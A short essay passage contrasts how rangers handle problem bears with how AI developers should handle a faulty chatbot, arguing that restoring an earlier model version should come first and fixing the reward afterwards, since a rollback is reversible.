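Killing an animal is usually a last resort because nobody can undo it. A developer can undo a rollback and keep the faulty version to study, so the sensible order of remedies is almost the reverse of the one for bears. A ranger should secure the food and give the animal time to change before considering removal. A developer who finds a serious fault can restore a sound earlier version first and correct the reward afterwards. This may mean losing some improvements and annoying users who liked the newer model.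 But if the developer waits until it has found the cause, a popular chatbot with the fault will go on talking to hundreds of millions of people in the meantime.
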